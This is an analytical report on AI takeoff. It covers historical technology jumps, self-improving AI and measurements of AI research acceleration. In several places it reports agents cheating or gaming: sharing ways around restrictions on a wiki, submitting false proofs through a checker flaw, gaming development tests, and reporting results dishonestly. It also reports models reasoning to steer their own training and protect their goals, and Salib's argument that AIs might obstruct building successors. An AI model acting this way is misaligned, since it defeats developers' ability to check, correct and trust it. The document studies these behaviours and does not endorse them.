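| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
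| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Many famous inventions are missing from the table. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, and the clearest effect of the printing press was faster growth in the number of books. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship. Trends in these features had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Jumps were rarer in measures closer to the purpose of a technology. For example, nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but it is unclear whether they made explosions cheaper.

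The size of a jump also depends on what kind of growth the researchers expected. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the size of British warships had followed a curve that headed towards infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve it was only 11 to 13 years ahead. A forecaster who already expects AI progress to accelerate will likewise find fewer jumps in the same data.

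Jumps often came with lasting changes in the speed of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those, such a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI capability would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### How far the historical record applies to AI

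Large robust jumps occurred in 32% of the trends. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, this is roughly an upper limit for technology as a whole. About 14% of the total progress in an average trend came from these jumps. For a chain that might fit decades of progress into a year, this share is a better guide than the annual rate of jumps, about 0.1%, because it does not depend on how quickly progress happens. It suggests that continuous progress is the better default, but that the chance of a jump is not negligible.

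The two AI trends in the study contained no jump of even ten years. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, and the largest departure in computer chess was about four years. This finding offers limited reassurance because ten years is a very long time in AI. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, ten years of progress amount to a 59,000-fold gain. An overnight ninefold gain would equal only two years of progress and would not appear in the study, but it could transform a laboratory's research.

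AI could also differ from other technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers several reasons for expecting this and finds none of them convincing, though it leaves the question open. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) One reason is Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The counterargument is that evolution did not select for science or engineering, so their late arrival does not show that these abilities are hard to develop gradually. AI companies, by contrast, work directly on useful abilities and would have reason to build and sell a partly capable version.

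Progress might also jump if intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, which somebody could discover all at once. But people have discovered many simple things, and large jumps are still rare. The success of general learning methods makes a simple algorithm more plausible than it was in 2008. Those methods are already in use, so their discovery can't cause a future jump, but the discovery of a new method that learns from far less data still could.

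A developer can copy a finished AI system cheaply, but copying does not by itself create a jump in progress, because the copies usually replace a slightly worse system that was already running on the same computers. Copying can magnify a jump that comes from something else.

The argument about competition with humans has become stronger. If all people had nearly the same ability, a steadily improving system would quickly go from useless to better than everyone. AI Impacts replied that human skill varies widely, but said that evidence of a narrow range would change its assessment. In mathematics, AI crossed most of the human range in about two years. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 AI was solving extremely hard problems designed for top experts.

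### Smooth growth with abrupt effects

Several of the jumps in the table came from steady progress that did not affect the record at first. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of a fast ocean liner. Aeroplanes then became faster year after year, but none could set an Atlantic record until 1919, when one had the range to cross the ocean. The record then jumped because it reflected sixteen years of improvement in speed at once. The missile of 1957 was also bound to produce a jump, because an unpowered projectile must be extremely fast to travel that far.

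Long intellectual tasks can have a threshold of this kind. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and a single error ruins it. The table shows what happens as an AI system's error rate repeatedly halves.

| Errors per step | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 37% |
| 0.25% | 61% |

Progress would look steady to somebody who measured errors, but somebody who counted finished proofs would see almost none for the first two rows and then a rapid rise. Real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which changes the numbers but not the general pattern.

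Automation of AI research could have a similar effect. Under Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic, the maximum speed-up is tenfold when AI does 90% of the work and a hundredfold when it does 99%. Once AI does all the work, human speed no longer limits the speed-up. If the automated share rose steadily, most of the acceleration could therefore come near the end, unless experiments or chips had become the bottleneck by then.

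Crossing a threshold does not always lead to sudden change in the things people care about. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that would be a hundred times more useful if its bullets travelled slightly faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers who knew this would spend heavily to reach that speed, and the first such gun would cost so much that buyers would gain little at first. The same reasoning applies to AI when companies can predict a threshold and compete to cross it. It applies less well if they do not know where the threshold is, or if the last improvement turns out to be cheap.

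### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest recent test. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reported that AI had become useful to mathematicians but that no single new result was "a world-beating breakthrough". In August, an internal OpenAI model solved ten major open problems using about $2,000 of computing at a released model's prices, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 more. On November 20, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

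djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had fallen. AI and mathematicians working with it resolved 32 in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. At the average rate for those 34 years, 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years, so on AI Impacts' scale this is a jump of over 33 years. Measured against the best earlier year, which had four solutions, the jump is only seven and a half years. Either way the change felt abrupt to the people closest to it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens calls one of the October theorems a result he had thought was "complete science fiction".

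AI's mathematical ability may have risen less abruptly than the count of open problems it solved. A list of open problems contains only those that mathematicians have been unable to solve. A system slightly weaker than the best mathematicians therefore scores close to zero, however quickly it is improving, while a slightly stronger one can solve many problems in a row. Before 2026, easier tests had already shown a rapid climb from school mathematics to expert problems, with gold-medal performances at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025.

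The amount of effort changed as well. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and that a typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. Mathematicians could never have given thousands of hard problems their full attention within a few months. OpenAI obtained results on 9% of the problems, and 63% of those results were complete solutions, so the model had passed the threshold for only a minority of hard problems. It also did more than look for counterexamples, which made up only 21% of the results.

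None of this rules out a real jump in ability. In August it was unclear how much better OpenAI's internal model was than publicly available models, and there is too little public evidence from April to October to tell a sudden improvement from a steady one. A threshold effect is still the better explanation, because ability had already been rising quickly for two years, and the problems were chosen for having defeated mathematicians, which is where such an effect should appear.

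The case also shows why the different meanings of fast takeoff need separate measurements. The number of solutions jumped, but no single project pulled far ahead of the others, since OpenAI's October release and Anthropic's Riemann result came less than seven weeks apart. World output has hardly had time to change. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he was confident that people who understood the ideas would find some. The lesson for a chain of AI systems is that AI's very low success rate on a research task is weak evidence that success is far away.

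### False jumps and hidden jumps

Unreleased models can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a company's internal models gain one point a month on some index. If the company releases a model every six months, outsiders see gains of six points. If it then waits a year before the next release, they see a gain of twelve points and may conclude that the pace of progress has doubled. Publishing many results on one day has the same effect, because outsiders see the date of publication instead of the dates of discovery. Forecasters should therefore plot each model by the date its developer first had it working, where that is known.

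A company that catches up with its rivals can create the same impression. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd examined Claude Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic announced it. On Anthropic's own capability index, the model appeared to bring six months of progress in two, but outside estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index put it on trend. A reader pointed out that both figures used the same data, and that the second converted them to allow comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models. The model was therefore well ahead of Anthropic's own trend but close to the trend for the whole field. Todd thought that a fluke, catching up, or an unusually large training run explained the gain better than a feedback loop did. A company cannot keep enlarging its training runs at an exceptional rate, so an increase of that kind brings forward progress that later models would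 otherwise have made.

The opposite mistake is to overlook a real jump because a chart has a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. If a laboratory's research output tripled every year for twenty years, it would grow about 3.5 billion times. On a logarithmic chart of that growth, a new system that doubled output overnight would put the next point only 3% of the chart's height above the trend line, and most readers would take it for noise. An ordinary scale makes steady exponential growth look like a sudden jump, because the early years appear flat and the latest years appear steep. Stating the departure from the trend both in years of earlier progress and as a multiple of the expected value avoids both errors.

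Thresholds require a different kind of measurement. Grace argues that someone who plotted rocket speeds alongside aeroplane speeds could have predicted the missile jump, because rockets were improving faster and would cross the Atlantic as soon as they were fast enough. The records for crossing the ocean didn't show this because no rocket had yet made the crossing. For AI research, the corresponding measurements are error rates on long projects, partial progress on problems that no system has solved, and the share of the work that still needs people.

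## Judging whether one system could find, copy or create others

A capable AI system could bring others into play in four ways. Each has its own requirements and adds something different to the chain.

| Mechanism | What it needs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a successor | Judgement about what to build, control of a training run, a reliable test of the result | A system more capable than its maker |
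| Running many copies | Chips, electricity, access to the model's parameters | More work of the same quality |
| Searching a space of designs | An automatic score, enough computing power to try many candidates | The best design that the score can recognise |
| Working with existing systems | Access to them, a way to communicate, a way to judge their work | Abilities that the first system lacks |

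One AI "locating" another could mean searching for a design or finding an existing system. A design search can produce a system that nobody has built, so it can extend the chain. Finding an existing system only gives access to abilities that already exist, although two systems may achieve more together than separately.

### Designing a successor

Good's argument relies on this mechanism, and it is the most demanding one. A system would have to decide what to improve, plan the experiments, train the new model and judge whether it was better. Schlak (2026) wrote in the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* that by July 2026 AI had improved only small parts of its own software, such as code that affects how quickly a model trains.

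The computer scientist Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told the magazine that people still chose which part of the code to improve and that AI was not good enough at evaluating its own results. A system that can't tell whether a change helped may get no further than its first round. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, thinks that solutions to every obstacle exist and only need refining, but he put the chance of success within two years at about 10%.

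The closest published attempt is A-Evolve-Training, a system described in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026). It ran the whole post-training process for a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement, in four rounds over several weeks. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, and used the evaluation results to select what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth out of about 4,000.

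Partway through, candidates began setting records on the system's own development test without improving on the outside target. The system detected this and began to treat a high score on that test as evidence against a candidate. This is a small example of the judgement that Yang found lacking. But people had set the objective and the range of permitted changes, and the system did not have to pretrain a model. A good leaderboard score also does not show that the improved model would be better at running the next round, which a chain requires.

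### Searching a space of designs

In a design search, a program generates candidates, scores them and uses the best ones to generate more. Nobody has to understand why a candidate works. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, language models propose changes to a program and a fixed evaluator scores each version. The company reported in 2025 that one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power, and that another sped up a piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%.

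The second discovery creates a feedback loop, because an AI system sped up the training of later AI systems. The 23% gain in one piece of code saved only 1% of training time, because that code accounted for only about a twentieth of the total. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving is worth about three days of progress.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped to develop, searches for improvements to an AI agent's own code. It is named after an older proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber for a machine that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are very hard to construct, so the newer system tests each change on coding tasks instead. It also keeps an archive of earlier versions, because a mediocre version may lead to a good one later. Its developers reported that its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from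 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so all the improvement came from the harness around it.

How accurately a search scores candidates can matter more than how many it considers. Suppose the quality of random designs follows a bell curve, and a search picks the design with the highest score. The table shows how far above average the chosen design's quality is likely to be, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread).

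| Designs tried | With a perfect test | With a test whose correlation with quality is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

Ten tries with a perfect test can achieve almost as much as a thousand with a weaker one. Systems such as AlphaEvolve do better than random sampling because each round builds on the last. But repeated selection with a weak test also favours designs that exploit the test's faults.

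Researchers have concentrated on problems that a computer can check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) examined 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% of them measured improvement against something like a test suite, an answer key or a numerical target, and that the procedure for making improvements was almost always a fixed program.

### What 1,250 papers on self-improvement show

The survey by Chen and colleagues covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. It distinguishes bounded self-refinement from open-ended self-improvement, two processes often confused in the literature. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external standard. Open-ended self-improvement also changes the standard or the method of improvement, leaving nothing fixed outside the loop. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind, usually with people auditing the outcome.

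Self-improvement worked best where the check was strongest. Formal proof checkers rank highest in the survey, and a model's unaided opinion of its own work ranks lowest. In one benchmark from the survey, human-written instructions raised an agent's success rate by 16.2 points, while instructions written by language models brought no measurable gain. In another, leading models failed to act honestly 34.2% of the time on tasks where the only honest answer was to admit failure, and an AI that reports false results is a poor judge of its successor.

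Training can fail even when the checks are reliable. In one study of repeated training for coding, success rates rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward depended on a genuine test of the code.

Several 2026 projects therefore try to improve the evaluator together with the system. One, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, develops agents and their evaluators side by side. Chen and colleagues count at least five independent versions of this idea and say that whether it works is the pivotal question for the next two years. The danger, as with any AI grader, is that the evaluator has the same faults as the system it judges.

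The survey also covers theoretical arguments that a closed system can't improve itself without limit. One concludes that self-training needs either a continuing supply of information from outside or a different kind of architecture. These results are evidence against a mind improving without limit by reflection alone, but they apply less to an AI company, which constantly gets new information from experiments, users and the physical world. Chen and colleagues note that none of the theorems limits what bounded self-improvement could achieve under human direction.

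The survey's main gap is unpublished work by companies, so the scarcity of open-ended systems in public papers is only weak evidence that the leading laboratories have none.

### Running many copies

Copying is the easiest mechanism to carry out, but its effect is also the easiest to overestimate, because duplicated effort makes research output grow more slowly than the number of agents. If a laboratory's AI workforce grew 4.6-fold in a year, the rate that Li found for the world's capacity to run agents, its research output would grow by 4.6 to the power λ, where λ is an exponent that accounts for duplicated effort. Output would rise about 2.1 times with a λ of 0.5, and 1.8 times with the λ of 0.4 in Epoch AI's GATE model. At a λ of 0.5, doubling research output takes four times as many agents, and a tenfold increase takes a hundred times as many.

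Very large numbers of copies could still matter a lot. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of the memory that limits chip production to estimate how many chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 to 2027. They concluded that two years' output could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models, or billions running cheaper ones.

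Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) reports a longer extrapolation by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind. He estimates that effective AI computing capacity has been growing about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. Even with a λ of 0.5, that would raise research output 100,000-fold, if experiments kept pace. But there are no data on what λ would be for such a large increase, and chips or electricity could run short long before then.

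Extra copies can make up for a low success rate if a computer can recognise a correct answer. For example, if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. But if the model lacks an idea that the problem requires, its chance is zero and more attempts won't help. And if nobody can recognise the correct answer, it may go unnoticed among the wrong ones. Copies therefore help most in the same fields as automated search.

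For now, companies decide how many copies run. Frontier reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once, under human supervision, on its most-used internal platform. A system that copied itself without permission would need hardware that someone else controls. Unless it obtained a large share of the world's chips, it probably wouldn't speed up AI research much, although it could still be dangerous.

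### Finding existing systems

Developers already connect agents so that one can delegate work to another. It is harder to judge whether agents would find each other if nobody had connected them.

In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) reports that researchers discovered 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had been given the task of looking up information on the web and were meant only to read it, but they used the wiki to ask for answers, pool their results and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

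This is good evidence that agents can start to cooperate without being told to. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could pick out an unfamiliar, more capable system and use it to improve itself. The agents had the same developer and apparently the same task, and they mainly gained answers. The case also shows how a forecaster could misread a benchmark, since sharing answers raises each agent's score without making any of them more capable.

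Social sites for AI agents are harder to interpret. Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site, opened in January 2026, and its owner's AI agent supposedly wrote its code. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls its content uniquely messy evidence. On a similar site for papers by AI agents, *Autoreflection* found that the participants in a discussion could have been one agent, several of that agent's assistants or people pretending to be AI. An agent looking for a capable partner would face the same uncertainty, and would have to test a stranger's abilities before relying on it.

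### Superintelligence as a collective

ASI is defined by what AI can do, so a group of systems could qualify even if none of its members did. Genewein suggests that billions of fast agents of roughly human ability might collectively be a superintelligence if they coordinated well. Not every member would have to be good at everything. Schneider's "savant" systems could make up for one another's weaknesses, as long as some part of the group could divide up problems and judge the results.

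Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, say that the idea of a single mind improving itself to superintelligence is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Language allowed knowledge to accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy allowed institutions to manage more than any member understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of agents, which can split into copies, divide a task and recombine their results.

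Their evidence from AI comes from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which work through a problem in text before answering. Both produced something like a debate between different points of view, and encouraging this made their answers more accurate. Training that rewarded only accuracy also made the debates more common. These findings suggest that structured disagreement improves reasoning. But each debate took place inside one model, so they also show that a single system can supply some of the variety that a group would.

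The historical argument also has a gap, because people could not redesign their brains and had to improve their tools and organisation instead. AI developers can improve individual models as well as the way many of them work together. History therefore makes a collective route plausible, but it does not make a single, very capable system unlikely.

A collective of AI systems can also share blind spots, like the company staffed entirely by copies of Ava. Suppose each agent gets 20% of questions wrong. If the errors are independent, a majority vote of five agents is wrong about 6% of the time, and a vote of fifteen is wrong only 0.4% of the time. But if the agents run on the same model and all make the same mistake on 10% of questions, the group is wrong at least 10% of the time, however large it is.

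Coordination also becomes harder as more agents are added. A hundred agents can form 4,950 pairs and a thousand can form almost 500,000, so they can't all check with one another. A hierarchy reduces the number of exchanges but makes the group depend on the agents at the top. One analysis in the survey by Chen and colleagues compared 34 ways of spending extra computing power on a problem, including debate and combinations of several agents. The largest gain over ordinary step-by-step reasoning was 7.1 percentage points, and it required about 20 times as much computing power. As computing power increased, simple voting soon stopped helping, but using several agents kept improving results for longer.

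### Google DeepMind's conference of a hundred agents

In 2026 Google DeepMind placed a hundred agents in a simulated mathematics conference. According to Pixel Magazine's *Deepmind encheu uma sala com 100 agentes de IA* (2026), they all ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same core instructions but different scientific personas. They could use a public forum, private messages and a shared library. They had to prove 71 conjectures, ranging from simple exercises to open problems, and were warned in their instructions that false proofs would earn no points.

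Le Fil IA's *Des agents IA dénoncent leurs collègues tricheurs* (2026) reports that the group properly proved 37 of the conjectures in less than an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34 with false proofs. Only 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating, according to Constantin's *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (2026).

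A small minority therefore spoiled almost half of the results. The channels that let agents build on one another's work also spread a method for cheating, and the people in charge read the complaints only after the contest had ended. But the agents had identical parameters, and still some cheated, some objected and many did neither, so the experiment does not support the strongest version of the worry about shared errors. The fault was in the checker, which all the agents depended on. A better checker would have stopped the false proofs, but much scientific work has no equivalent of a proof checker.

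The experiment is also limited evidence that a group can outperform its members. To show that, researchers would have to compare the group with a single agent that had the same total computing power.

### Would a system want a successor with other goals?

A system that can build a better one might still have a reason not to. People usually assume it would want to, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* concludes for this reason that AIs able to improve themselves probably will.

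The law professor Peter Salib disagrees, arguing in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable system with different goals would threaten its maker for the same reasons it might threaten people. He uses words such as "fear" metaphorically, since his argument requires only that AI systems act as if they had goals.

Salib argues that an AI could not reliably pass on its goal by giving its successor the same training target, because a system often learns a goal that merely resembles its target. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training, so the AI learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless. In the same way, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value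 bending metal. If it trained a more capable successor on the same target, the successor might come to value casting metal instead, and the two would compete for materials.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on which of three abilities it gains first: recognising this danger, improving itself, or giving a successor the goals it intends (alignment). He expects recognition to be the easiest and alignment the hardest, so an AI would understand the danger before it could remove it. He therefore predicts that if the decision were left to AI systems, progress would pause at roughly human level until they had solved alignment. He also thinks they could cooperate to prevent a race more easily than people can.

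The main weakness of this prediction is that companies, not AI systems, decide whether to build the next model. A system's preferences would slow the chain only if it could refuse or obstruct the work. A system that mainly wanted to do what its developers asked might also welcome a successor that did this better. And if some systems held back while others were indifferent to their successors' goals, the indifferent ones would determine how fast the chain advanced unless the rest could stop them.

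Salib's argument is also weaker for copies and faster hardware, which need not involve new training. He replies that a copy would be a competitor if each system valued only its own output, and that running much faster might itself change a system's goals. Both are possible, but training a different model is a clearer danger. An AI might modify itself instead of building a rival, but Salib answers that the modified system might have new goals and would not want to change back.

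Recent observations bear on his assumption that AI would recognise the danger early. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of the safety organisation Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might influence later models through training. For example, it considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future. The researchers had not tried to produce this reasoning, and the tasks did not mention training.

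OpenAI found similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and at other times considered this effect and went ahead anyway. It also wrote some requests for its outputs to be left out of training.

These findings fit Salib's view that AI would understand how training can change goals before it could build a successor alone, but they do not show that a model would refuse to help build one. GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, and Højmark and Newman suspect that this habit grew out of attempts to work out what training would reward. They warn that the same reasoning could help a model preserve bad goals by behaving well only during training. This reasoning could also undermine Salib's prediction of a pause, because a system that could pass its goals on to a successor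 would have less reason to avoid building one.

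## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Any forecast of the chain has to start from how much AI contributes to AI research now. Two measures of that contribution are easy to confuse. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. The pace of progress is how fast AI capability rises, relative to a stated earlier period. The pace rises less than labour uplift does, because progress also depends on chips and because faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. For example, a company whose staff work four times as fast might improve its models only one and a half times as fast.

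### Counting code

The simplest statistic is the share of code that AI writes. By May 2026, Claude was writing 80% of the code at Anthropic, up from a few per cent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and because the other 20% includes code that no person wrote either.

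Even an exact figure for the share of code AI writes would not show how much faster programmers work. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day, and AI now writes 80% of the code. If AI writes 80 of the 100 lines and the programmer spends the saved time checking them, output has not changed. If the programmer still writes 100 lines and AI adds 400, output has risen fivefold.

Measuring output per person avoids this problem. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, after the figure had stayed flat for four years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

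Kwa (2026) calculated what an eightfold rise in code would mean for labour uplift. He divides research into coding and everything else, such as planning and interpreting results, and assumes that AI helps only with the coding:

uplift = M^β

M is the factor by which code output has risen, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. It would be about 1.9 if β were 0.3, and about 4.3 if β were 0.7.

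The estimated uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers move time from coding to other tasks. For their code output to have risen eightfold anyway, AI must have made each hour of coding much more productive, about 23 times as productive in one of Kwa's cases. Together with the extra time for other tasks, this gives an uplift of 2.75. If extra code is a good substitute, researchers spend more of the day coding, so each hour needs to be only about five times as productive, and the uplift is 2.9.

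The eightfold figure is less certain. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers added roughly 1.83 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI, by the central estimate. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful output rose only 4.4-fold, and the uplift is about 2. People also use AI for work they would never have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that, according to the engineer in charge, would have taken a person four years. Nobody would otherwise have spent four years on them, so they were worth less to Anthropic than four years of its usual work. Kwa weighs these doubts and arrives at a central estimate of about 2.5 for the uplift from coding agents alone.

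### Asking the researchers

A survey can cover thinking, reading and planning as well as code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was a fourfold productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explains that a fourfold labour uplift would mean the company would be just as well off if it gave up AI and every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, meetings included. He thought an uplift that large was very unlikely.

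People can misjudge even whether AI helps them. The developers in METR's 2025 experiment believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. Kwa notes that the error was partly due to inexperience with the tools, which Anthropic's staff do not share.

Estimates also depend on whether people are asked about speed or value. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For example, someone who uses AI to make an optional chart ten times faster gains very little value.

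In May 2026 METR criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had cited in February as evidence that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also said that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. Its criticism shows that this survey was weak evidence of how much AI contributes, but not that such surveys exaggerate AI's contribution.

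*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal emoji polls on Slack in October 2026, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The average was 4 in March, but the March and October polls used different formats, so the rise does not show that the uplift tripled.

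### Benchmarks of research work

In one benchmark, Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. These speed-ups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they do not predict savings in real training runs.

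Another of Anthropic's tests was closer to a whole research project. Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, and the computing cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

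Anthropic also tested how well Claude judges what to try next. It picked 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

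Such tests usually measure what a model can do on a prepared task, not how much that ability adds to a laboratory where chips, colleagues and other projects also limit what gets done.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The pace of progress reflects all those limits, because it includes only the gains that lead to better models. The most thorough attempt to measure it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

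METR did not try Anthropic's unreleased models, but it had their benchmark scores. Brinsa reports that METR also learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees. METR could therefore date each model from when it began to help with research rather than from when the public first saw it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and not everyone on its team agreed with the central judgement. The restriction to well-specified tasks is important, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left it out, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

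The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows how fast scores have risen since October 2025 relative to the earlier trend, and how many months a year of progress at the new pace would have taken at the earlier one.

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier trend | Earlier progress in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 months |
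| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 months |
| Alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 months |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 months |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The range across methods is wider because the result also depends on assumptions such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would leave almost no acceleration to explain.

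METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the lower figure would understate Anthropic's progress.

Anthropic's own estimates had been moving in the same direction. In April it described the acceleration as "well short of" a doubling, and in its public August report it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*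 (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Some outsiders had expected much less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### What Anthropic removed

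Readers cannot check the central conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of research bottlenecks, among other material. Anthropic said they protected confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

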